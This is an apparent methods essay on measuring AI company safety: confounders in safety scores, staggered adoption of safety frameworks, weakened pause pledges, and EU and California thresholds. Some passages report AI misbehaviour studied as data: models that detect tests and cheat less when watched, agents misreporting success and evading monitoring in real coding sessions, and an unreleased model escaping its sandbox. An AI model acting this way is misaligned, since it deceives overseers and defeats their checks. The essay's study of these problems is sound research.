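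Emmerson and colleagues let readers of their dashboard include capability in the safety score. For a safety score s and a capability score c, both out of 100, the combined score is s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where w is a weight that the reader chooses. The formula penalises capability because misbehaviour by a more capable model could do more damage. For example, suppose a stronger model scores 90 for safety and 70 for capability, and a weaker one scores 70 and 20. The stronger model leads by 90 to 70 at w = 0 but trails by 52 to 75 at w = 0.5. This adjustment is reasonable for estimating danger, but it doesn't remove capability as a confounder. Removing it would require comparing models of similar capability, which leaves even fewer companies.

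Release date causes a similar problem. If the whole industry is getting better at preventing reward hacking, a company with newer models in the test will look more careful than its rivals. This may explain part of Google's wide range, since Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation than the Gemini 4 models. But date doesn't explain all of it. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon are only six days apart, and the models' rates are 18.6 and 8.0 percent. Google's company-wide policies can hardly have changed much in that time, so the gap is more likely due to differences between the two models or to chance.

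### Models that recognise tests

These comparisons all assume that models behave the same way in tests as in real use. OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *AI safety*. Anthropic noted a tendency towards awareness of being tested in an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

Test recognition can reverse a safety ranking. Suppose one model cheats on 10 percent of real tasks and never recognises a test, so its measured rate is also 10 percent. A second model cheats on 20 percent of real tasks but on only 2 percent of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, its measured rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 percent. The second model then appears to cheat just over half as often as the first, although it cheats twice as often on real tasks.

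Testing more models from the same company doesn't average out an error they share. A company's models learn from similar data by similar methods, so if one of them behaves better when it recognises a test, the others probably do too. Their scores would all be too good, and the agreement between them would make the result look more reliable than it is.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which stops models from learning the answers in training. A model could still recognise an unfamiliar question as a test from its style. Emmerson and colleagues tried to make their questions more natural by placing them in invented workplaces, with documents and earlier conversations. On the published questions, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash scored 81 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80. In the workplace scenarios, Qwen fell to 64 and GPT rose to 88. Qwen may have seen the published questions in training,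 or it may handle long documents badly. GPT may be safer in realistic work, or it may have detected that the workplace was fake. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanations are right.

Testers can also fail to recognise cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable. Efroni therefore builds known loopholes into the tasks, so that software can detect when a model uses one. This makes the count more reliable for those loopholes, but a model could still use a different one unnoticed.

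Another approach is to study real work, where there is no test for a model to recognise. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote software for actual users. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. Comparing companies on such data is confounded because users choose which model gets which job. A company whose customers set harder tasks could show more misbehaviour even if its models were no worse. A software platform could avoid this by sending each job to a randomly chosen model.

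## Safety frameworks adopted at different dates

A safety framework applies to a whole company, so testing more of the company's models can't isolate the framework's effect. But companies adopted their frameworks at different dates. From September 2023 to February 2025, some frontier developers had one and others didn't yet, so a researcher can compare how the two groups changed over that time. Economists often study laws this way when some states pass them earlier than others.

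### The adoption record

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic developed the policy with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

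Four days after Google DeepMind's publication, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had promised to publish a framework before the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. The full pledge, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

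By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version and still counted twelve companies in September 2026. Companies had revised existing frameworks during the year, but no new company had adopted one. The dates below come from Zhu's collection, and the scores come from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, who rated the versions in force in 2025.

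| Company | First framework | Latest version, if revised | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 19, 2023 | July 8, 2026 | 34% |
| OpenAI | December 18, 2023 (beta) | April 15, 2025 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | May 17, 2024 | April 17, 2026 | 20% |
| Naver | June 17, 2024 | July 7, 2026 | 10% |
| Magic | July 2, 2024 | | 11% |
| Meta | February 3, 2025 | April 7, 2026 | 21% |
| G42 | February 6, 2025 | | 24% |
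| Microsoft | February 8, 2025 | February 2026 | 18% |
| Amazon | February 9, 2025 | | 18% |
| xAI | February 10, 2025 (draft) | June 30, 2026 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | February 17, 2025 | | 16% |
| Cohere | February 2025 | | 8% |

(Naver is a South Korean internet company, Magic an American start-up that builds coding models, and G42 a technology group from the United Arab Emirates.)

Eight of the twenty signatories are missing from the table. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page that tracks the pledge, lists six that had published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a safety framework for severe risks.

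METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Eleven include measures to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven include an intention to test models in a way that brings out their full capabilities. Six frameworks have all nine elements, while Cohere's has four.

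It isn't always clear which developers have adopted which practices. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four frameworks in September 2024, leaving out Naver's, which was three months old. In its March 2025 edition, METR found nothing in NVIDIA's framework that set conditions for halting development, but in December it found some. Zhu's collection has only one version of that framework, so METR apparently read the same document differently.

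### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences compares the change in units that adopted a practice with the change over the same time in units that did not. Suppose a developer's models comply with 30 percent of dangerous requests in the year before it adopts a framework and 18 percent in the year after. Over the same two years, a rival without a framework goes from 28 to 22 percent. The adopter improved by 12 points, but the rival improved by 6 without any framework, so the estimated effect is the remaining 6:

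(18 − 30) − (22 − 28) = −6

The subtraction removes two kinds of confounder. One is a permanent feature of one company, such as a cautious founder, that affects its results equally in both years. The other is anything that affects both companies equally in the same year, such as a better training method that the whole industry adopts.

The result still depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without the framework, the adopter would have improved by the same 6 points as its rival. Nobody can check this directly because it concerns the missing Y(0). Researchers usually look at whether the two companies changed by similar amounts in earlier years. Similar changes are reassuring, but the adopter's trend may still diverge from its rival's in the year it adopts, for instance because it wrote the framework to prepare for a much more capable model. The method also assumes no interference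 between the two companies.

### How a standard regression can get the sign wrong

When many companies adopt at different dates, researchers have traditionally put all of them into one regression:

outcome = company effect + period effect + τ × adopted + error

The variable "adopted" is 0 before a company has a framework and 1 afterwards, and τ is supposed to be the average effect of having one. This works if the effect is the same for every company and stays constant after adoption. If the effect grows with time, the estimate of τ can be badly wrong.

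In a hypothetical example, two companies each have a safety score that would stay at 0 without a framework. Company A adopts one in period 2, and its score rises to 1 immediately and to 3 in period 3. Company B adopts one in period 3, and its score rises to 1 immediately.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0 | **1** | **3** |
| Company B | 0 | 0 | **1** |

The scores in bold are those with a framework, so the true effects are 1, 3 and 1. From period 1 to period 2, A gains 1 and B, which has no framework yet, gains nothing. The difference is correct, at 1 − 0 = 1. From period 2 to period 3, B adopts a framework and gains 1. The regression uses A as the comparison because A's status doesn't change, but A's score rises by 2 because its framework is still taking effect. The difference is therefore 1 − 2 = −1.

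The regression averages the two comparisons and gives an effect of 0. If A had reached 4 in period 3, the regression would give −0.5, and frameworks would appear to do harm even though every true effect is positive. The effects of real frameworks could easily grow over time like this, because a company needs time to hire testers and build the tests it has promised.

Several newer estimators avoid the bad comparison. The Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator calculates a separate effect for each group of companies that adopted at the same time, comparing them only with companies that haven't adopted yet or never do. The Sun and Abraham estimator compares each group with companies that never adopt or, if there are none, with the last to adopt. The Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess estimator uses only data from companies that hadn't adopted at the time to predict how each adopter would have done without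 adopting, then subtracts that prediction from the actual outcome.

All three need companies without a framework for comparison. In the example, they would correctly estimate an effect of 1 for company A in period 2 but could not estimate an effect for period 3, when every company has a framework. The same problem arises with the real companies. OpenAI could serve as a comparison for Anthropic for three months, and Google DeepMind for eight. Since February 2025, the developers without a framework have been companies such as Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Because these companies trail the leaders and mostly work under different laws, comparing against them is a poor way to estimate what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done without a framework.

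### False alarms with few adopters

Even an unbiased estimate can be off by chance, and the usual way of measuring how far off it might be fails when few units receive the treatment. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a treatment that has no effect, with 100 untreated units for comparison. A test at the 5 percent level should find an effect 5 percent of the time. The standard test found one 84 percent of the time with one treated unit, 35 percent with two, 22 percent with three, 16 percent with four and 15 percent with five.

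The cause lies in the formula for the variance of a difference between two averages:

variance = σ₁²/N₁ + σ₀²/N₀

Here N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of treated and untreated units, and σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances within each group. With one treated unit and 100 untreated ones, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first term. The standard method estimates σ₁² from how far the treated units lie from their own average. With a single treated unit that distance is zero, so the estimate of σ₁² is also zero and only the small second term remains. In the simulation, the true variance was about 99 times the average estimate.

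The same thing happens in difference-in-differences, even when researchers cluster their standard errors by company, the usual precaution against treating repeated observations of one company as independent. Adding more untreated companies doesn't help either, because the problem depends on the number of treated units, not their share of the total. The simulation was also a fairly easy case, with normally distributed outcomes and the same variance in both groups. Alvarez and colleagues warn that five treated units could produce more false alarms in other settings. Some newer estimators for staggered adoption have the same weakness.

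Other methods can give valid tests with few treated units, but they need another source for the missing information. Conley and Taber's method uses the untreated companies. It compares the adopter's change with the spread of changes among companies that didn't adopt, and assumes that chance affects both alike. This is doubtful if one company has millions of users and another has a few thousand, since rates at the smaller company will vary more by chance. Researchers can correct for size, but only with many untreated companies from which to estimate its effect. For a single adopter, the p-value also can't fall below 1/(N₀ + 1), where N₀ is the number of untreated companies. With Anthropic as the adopter and the eleven later adopters as the comparison, the minimum is 1 in 12. With all 19 other Seoul signatories it is 1 in 20, which only just reaches the 5 percent significance level.

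Another approach compares the adopter with its own past. If the outcome after adoption is more unusual than in any earlier period, the framework may be the reason. This approach doesn't require companies to be similar, but it assumes that the outcome's random variation follows the same pattern throughout. It also needs a long record, because with T periods the smallest possible p-value is 1/T. Reaching 5 percent takes 20 periods, or five years of quarterly data, and few things about frontier AI have stayed stable for that long.

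With several adopters, a researcher can estimate an effect for each one, then flip the signs of those estimates in every possible combination and average each set. If frameworks do nothing, the actual average should be typical of the averages from the flipped sets. This test needs at least six adopters to reach the 5 percent level. It assumes that the errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the true effect, and it doesn't allow for predictable differences between companies in how well their frameworks work. SaferAI's scores vary widely, which makes such differences likely.

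A permutation test of the adoption dates assumes that every order of adoption was equally likely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have adopted their frameworks in only six orders (3 × 2 × 1), so the p-value can't fall below one in six, however well the real order fits the safety data. There are 95,040 ways to assign all twelve companies to the actual dates, counting the seven that published in February 2025 as tied. That is enough to allow a small p-value, but the p-value is meaningful only if something like a lottery decided the order.

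### What decided the real dates

The companies that adopted safety frameworks first already differed from those that adopted them later. In October 2023, the British government published 42 best practices for AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six companies' policies against them in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Anthropic scored 82 percent, Google DeepMind 75 and OpenAI 74, an average of 77. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which published frameworks only in February 2025, scored 75, 58 and 48, an average of 60. Anthropic already had a framework, which earned it some of its points, but the other five companies were scored before they adopted theirs.

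Difference-in-differences allows for companies that start at different levels, but not for companies that were already improving at different speeds. A company that takes safety more seriously may well improve faster, and one round of scores isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

The Seoul deadline helps a little. Meta or Amazon could choose whether to sign, but after that the summit in France largely set the month of publication, so the timing reflects less of what was happening inside each company. But seven companies publishing in the same month are closer to one event than to seven, and anything else that changed for them in early 2025 would look like an effect of their frameworks. The natural comparison group, the signatories that missed the deadline, is self-selected.

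The pledge may also have changed what companies did long before they published their frameworks. Signatories agreed in May 2024 to follow existing best practices, including having outsiders try to break their models' safeguards and reporting publicly on what the models can do. If Meta started such work that summer, the months before it published its framework in February 2025 already include part of the effect, and a study that dates the change to February will underestimate it. A framework may even describe what a company was doing anyway, in which case publishing it could have no effect even though the practices work well.

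The frameworks also differ, so adopting one isn't the same treatment at every company. According to METR's summary, Google DeepMind's framework covers five kinds of risk, including manipulation of the public and models that work against their developers, while Meta's covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI published a draft six months before its final version in August 2025, so a researcher has to choose which date counts as adoption. Some companies later weakened their frameworks, but a variable that stays at 1 after adoption doesn't record that.

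Outcomes are the hardest part to measure, because a study of Anthropic needs data from before September 2023, when hardly anyone was measuring harm from AI models systematically. Researchers could run today's safety tests on old models that are still available, which is easiest for models with downloadable weights. They could also use the results companies published at the time, but these are hard to compare. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that leading companies had no standard methods, often reported results too vaguely to be useful for policy, and rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards.

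Zhu's work comes close to this design, with changes in the frameworks themselves as the outcome. For each revision, Zhu checked how many of the important changes a reader could identify from the company's own account. In three revisions before California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026, a reader would have missed 60 percent of the changes. In five later revisions, a reader would have missed 67 percent. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions. Zhu also makes only one of the design's two comparisons, before and after the law. Without a separate group of companies outside the law, the results can't show whether the accounts would have become even less complete if it had not passed.

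### A more modest study

Even without measuring harm, a researcher could check whether companies published test results more often after adopting a framework. The outcome could be the share of a company's new models for which it published tests of dangerous capabilities within a month of release. Anyone can count this from archived web pages, using the same rule for every company and going back to its first models. This measures conduct rather than safety, but frameworks that don't change what companies do are unlikely to reduce harm.

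Suppose OpenAI published such tests for 25% of its models in the year before its framework and 75% afterwards, while Meta went from 25% to 50%. The framework's estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, or 25 percentage points. However, Meta had by then signed the Seoul pledge, which promised public reporting, so the pledge could have affected Meta's figure too. Ending the study on the day of the pledge would solve this, but would leave only eight months after adoption for Anthropic and five for OpenAI. Each company released only a few models in that time, so one unusual release could change the result.

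The count should also distinguish substantive reports from vague ones, or an increase in vague reports would look like progress. Results for a model with and without its safeguards, which Bowen and colleagues recommend reporting, are much more informative than a paragraph saying that the model passed its tests.

A better comparison may be between topics within one company. Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and biological weapons but not the automation of AI research. If Meta published more tests on cyberattacks and biological weapons after February 2025, but no more on automating AI research, a general move towards openness or a larger safety team could not easily explain the difference, because either should affect all three topics. The same check would work for G42, whose framework covers only biological threats and cyberattacks. The remaining confounder is that companies' frameworks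 probably cover the risks they already planned to test. Meta's earlier papers and job advertisements might show whether it was preparing those tests before it signed the pledge.

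## Comparing four companies that weakened their pause pledges

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped a promise to pause on their own if a model came too close to a dangerous capability. Studies of staggered adoption usually count a company as having a safety framework from the day it publishes one, which can overlook later reversals like these. A pause pledge can reduce harm only if the company still keeps it when a dangerous model arrives, so whether these pledges work depends partly on what makes companies abandon them.

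Four companies are far too few for a statistical test, but with so few, a researcher can read nearly everything they have published on the subject. A comparative case study takes this approach, closely examining a few cases chosen for their similarities and differences.

### What each company promised and changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it might lower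 its own safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. This history comes from *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to alone. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still doesn't commit Anthropic to following those recommendations unilaterally. The promise to delay development now appears only in an appendix and covers two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay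 as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Neither situation covers a close race in which one rival has not contained the risk.

In the policy, Anthropic justifies the change by citing a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but adds that this situation has not yet arisen. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also listed three difficulties with the old policy: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments were moving slowly, and one company alone might be unable to meet the requirements for more dangerous models.

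OpenAI changed course earlier. It had said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), published that April, allows the release of a model with "High" capability once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also relax its own, as long as it rigorously confirms the facts, announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model limits how much good its own safeguards can do. The framework still requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

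Google DeepMind's first framework didn't mention competitors' models. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September. But as Williams and colleagues note, it can still lower security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Its stated reason, which resembles Anthropic's, is that some measures protect society only if all the relevant developers take them.

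Meta tied its thresholds to rivals from the start. Under its February 2025 framework, a model counted as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model. A rival's equally dangerous model could therefore bring Meta's model below the threshold. Meta published a successor to the framework in April 2026. In an interview in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the AI Safety Index, said that Google DeepMind and Meta had both pledged to pause unilaterally and then "voided those commitments entirely". Williams and colleagues found no detailed justification from either company for measuring its risk against competitors.

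### Did the pledges really weaken?

Anthropic (2026) has partly disputed this reading. It wrote on its policy page in April, three months before the index came out, that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, and that version 3 had always allowed this. But this is much weaker than a promise to pause.

A better argument is that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic replied in the comments that Anthropic employees had explicitly said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

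In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals fell short, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. On this account, the pledge did weaken, but by less than the headlines suggested.

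OpenAI is harder to classify, because it later paused. In August 2026 it suspended frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two developments as background: a security incident involving its models, and early evidence that its coming model Astra might have Critical hacking ability. Either could have led to a pause even without a written pledge, so the pause doesn't show that the pledge worked. OpenAI also began rewriting the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

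The Future of Life Institute isn't neutral either. Axios notes that the Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. This doesn't make the finding wrong, but a second group of researchers should classify the pledges without seeing the Institute's verdict.

### Mill's two methods

The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the classic rules for comparing a few cases in *A System of Logic* (1843). Under the method of agreement, if several cases have the same outcome and share only one other circumstance, that circumstance is the likely cause. For example, if ten diners fall ill and the fish is the only dish they all ate, the fish is the likely cause. Under the method of difference, if a case with the outcome and a case without it differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or part of the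 cause.

No two companies differ in only one way, so social scientists use a looser version of the method of difference called the most-similar-cases design. They choose two cases that are as alike as possible in the relevant respects but have different outcomes, then look for an explanation among the remaining differences.

The table compares the four companies on four possible causes. The dates are those of the revisions considered here.

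| Company | Concern about rivals | Model near a danger threshold | California's disclosure law in force | New chief executive since the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (February 2026) | yes, its main stated reason | yes | yes | no |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | yes, in its framework | yes, by its own forecast | no | no |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | yes, in its framework | unclear | no | no |
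| Meta (April 2026) | yes, by implication | unclear | yes | no |

Concern about rivals is the only column with a yes for every company, but the method of agreement can't single it out as the cause because the companies have much more in common than the table shows. All four are American or American-owned, they compete for many of the same customers, and they have spent enormous sums on models that became much more capable over the same period. Any of these could equally explain why the companies weakened their pledges.

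Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, raised the same problem in July 2026 about the companies at the top of the index. He told Krishan that the top three might be good at safety because they are American, or because they are the richest companies and have worked on AI the longest, and declined to speculate which. These explanations can't be separated by looking only at the top three. xAI, which is American but was founded only in 2023, came seventh, so being American is evidently not enough for a high score. Alibaba's sixth place, despite its size and age, is a reason to doubt that experience or money would be enough either.

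### Sixteen combinations and four companies

Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways. A complete explanation would predict, for each combination, whether a company keeps its pledge, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible sets of predictions. The four companies cover two to four of the combinations, depending on how the table's unclear cells are resolved. Even if the rest of the table is correct, between 4,096 and 16,384 sets of predictions still fit the evidence.

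A researcher can discard some of those explanations as silly, but many of the serious ones involve causes that work together. For example, a pause pledge is easy to keep while a company's models are far from the threshold, but much harder once they are close, especially if rivals won't stop too. On this explanation, nearness to a threshold and competition each have little effect alone, but together they break the pledge.

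More cases would help if they included a company that made a similar pledge and kept it, because the method of difference requires that contrast. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba can't provide it because they have published no framework, so they had no such pledge to keep or weaken. xAI does have a framework, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure in it that connects crossing a threshold with a decision about release.

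NVIDIA is a more useful contrast, since it has apparently not changed its framework's conditions for halting development. But NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips, so it has much less to lose from a pause than a company whose main product is its latest model. Its unchanged framework therefore doesn't show what would have kept Anthropic to its pledge.

### Lieberson's criticism

In *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson argued that Mill's methods work only if causes are deterministic, meaning that a cause always produces its effect. They also assume a single cause, no interaction between causes and no measurement errors. Lieberson gave the example of two drunk drivers who approach a junction, where one runs a red light and crashes. Under the method of difference, we would conclude that running the light caused the crash and alcohol did not, because both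 drivers were drunk. Yet drinking makes accidents much more likely, and may be why the driver missed the light.

All of these assumptions are doubtful for the pause pledges. Competition probably makes a company more likely to weaken its pledge but doesn't guarantee that it will. Competition and nearness to a threshold may interact, as described above. Measurement error is also serious, because nobody agrees on exactly which pledges weakened or by how much.

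The strongest explanation in the table depends on a judgement about one paragraph in one document. OpenAI's framework still requires it to halt development at the Critical level. If a researcher decides that this counts as keeping the pledge, then OpenAI kept its pledge despite worrying about rivals and being near a threshold. Under Mill's rules, this would prove that those two conditions together aren't sufficient to make a company break its pledge, and the explanation would fail.

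Nearness is also hard to compare because companies define their thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows this for hacking. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depend on how much extra harm would result, so the same model could cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google's. Anthropic's version 3 has no threshold for hacking, so its models can't count as near one.

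### What a few cases can rule out

Other social scientists, including James Mahoney, have defended small comparisons for the more modest purpose of ruling out some claims about causes. A single case can refute the claim that a condition is necessary, if the outcome happened without it, or that it is sufficient, if the condition was present and the outcome didn't follow. A handful of cases still can't show how much a cause contributes on average.

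The table shows that companies could weaken their pledges without California's law being in force and without a change of chief executive. OpenAI relaxed its framework more than eight months before the law took effect, though a company can act in anticipation of a law. None of the four had changed its chief executive since making its pledge, though Meta appointed a new head of AI in 2025, which might count as a change of leadership under a broader definition. A small sample is enough for both conclusions, provided the companies really did weaken their pledges.

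Law could also have affected the pledges in more than one direction. Anthropic cited slow government action as a reason for changing its pledge, which suggests that stricter regulation might have helped it keep the pledge. But new laws also gave companies a reason to write separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published one in May, covering California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. A single yes-or-no column for "new law" can't distinguish these two effects.

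The timing of events and the documents in each case offer further evidence. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to show that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, version 3 of its policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped that requirement. Williams and Freund note that the expensive consequences of declaring a threshold crossed had given Anthropic an incentive not to do so.

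This sequence is strong evidence that being near a threshold mattered, but it doesn't rule out competition as a cause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company has good reason to prefer this explanation, since blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that a promise had become hard to keep. Competition and nearness to a threshold probably both played a part. Drafts and emails from before the decision would be better evidence than explanations written for the public.

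### Promises that depend on rivals

Mill's methods also treat the companies as separate cases, but their frameworks contain evidence that they are not. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with frameworks in October 2025 considered risk relative to competitors' models, some explicitly and others by implication. The six were Microsoft, Amazon and the four companies in the table. Researchers normally have to infer interference between cases from data, but OpenAI and Anthropic had stated in advance that a rival's conduct could change their own safeguards.

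This changes the definition of a causal effect. If one rival's choice also matters, a company has four possible outcomes instead of two: Y(1,1), Y(1,0), Y(0,1) and Y(0,0), where the first number is the company's own choice and the second is the rival's. Researchers who compare a careful company with a careless one observe the careful company's Y(1,0). But under a competitor-contingent clause, a careful company with a careless rival may stop being careful, so the comparison researchers most need may not last.

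Companies also borrow from one another's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that two of its new reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for which risks to track. If the idea of making safeguards depend on competitors' safeguards spread the same way after Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, the four retreats are more like one decision and three responses than four independent cases. Williams and Freund worry that version 3 will lead other companies to weaken their commitments too. The influence can also be good, since Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost.

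The argument for these clauses is that lowering safeguards adds little danger when an equally capable, unprotected model already exists. Williams and colleagues doubt this. A criminal may not know about the other model, may find it hard to use, or may get more help from two models than from one. Accidents such as harmful medical advice increase as more people use a poorly protected model. The risk of losing control also grows. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent, nearly double. A company also needs to know how capable its rival's model is and how well that model's safeguards work, but rivals often keep this information private.

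Later promises to pause are even more conditional. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these proposals would take effect only if several leading companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on verifiable terms. No company offered to stop first, and nobody specified what would start or end the pause. Researchers could not learn what one company's pause achieves from such a promise, because under its terms no company would pause alone.

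### Asking every company the same questions

Published frameworks are hard to compare because each company chooses its own terms and decides what to leave out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, from May 2026, avoided much of this problem by asking four companies the same questions and using inside access to examine the answers. Asking the same questions makes it more likely that different answers reflect differences between the companies rather than in how they write policy. Inside access helps distinguish practices that don't exist from those a company hasn't described publicly. If METR repeats the questions, it can also see what has changed at each company.

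The approach could fill the unclear cells in the table. An investigator could ask each company when someone first proposed changing the pledge, how close managers thought their next model was to a threshold, and which rivals they discussed. If Google DeepMind's managers decided to weaken their pledge while they believed every model was far below the thresholds, being close to a threshold could not be a necessary cause. However, the approach doesn't create more cases, and a company that refuses access may differ from those that allow it.

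## Legal thresholds and deadlines in the European Union and California

Companies choose whether to publish a safety framework or keep a promise to pause, so any study of the results has to separate the effects of the practice from those of the company's reasons for choosing it. Laws leave companies less choice, and the European Union and California both impose safety duties, from a fixed date, on AI developers whose models or revenues exceed a fixed size. Comparing a model that such a law barely covers with a very similar one that it barely excludes could show what the law achieves.

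### Who the laws cover

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Their developers must test them and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Act's *Article 51* presumes that a model is advanced enough for these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic computer calculations. The European Commission can also apply the rules to a model below this threshold if it decides that the model is as capable or has as much impact.

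California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10²⁶ operations. This total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as initial training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. Most of the duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what would count as a violation.

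| Rule | Who it covers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties, new models | Models above 10²⁵ operations (presumed) released from the start date | August 2, 2025 |
| EU enforcement | The same models; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | August 2, 2026 |
| EU duties, older models | Models above 10²⁵ operations already on the market before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
| SB 53, basic duties | Developers that have trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | January 1, 2026 |
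| SB 53, full duties | The same developers, if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year | January 1, 2026 |

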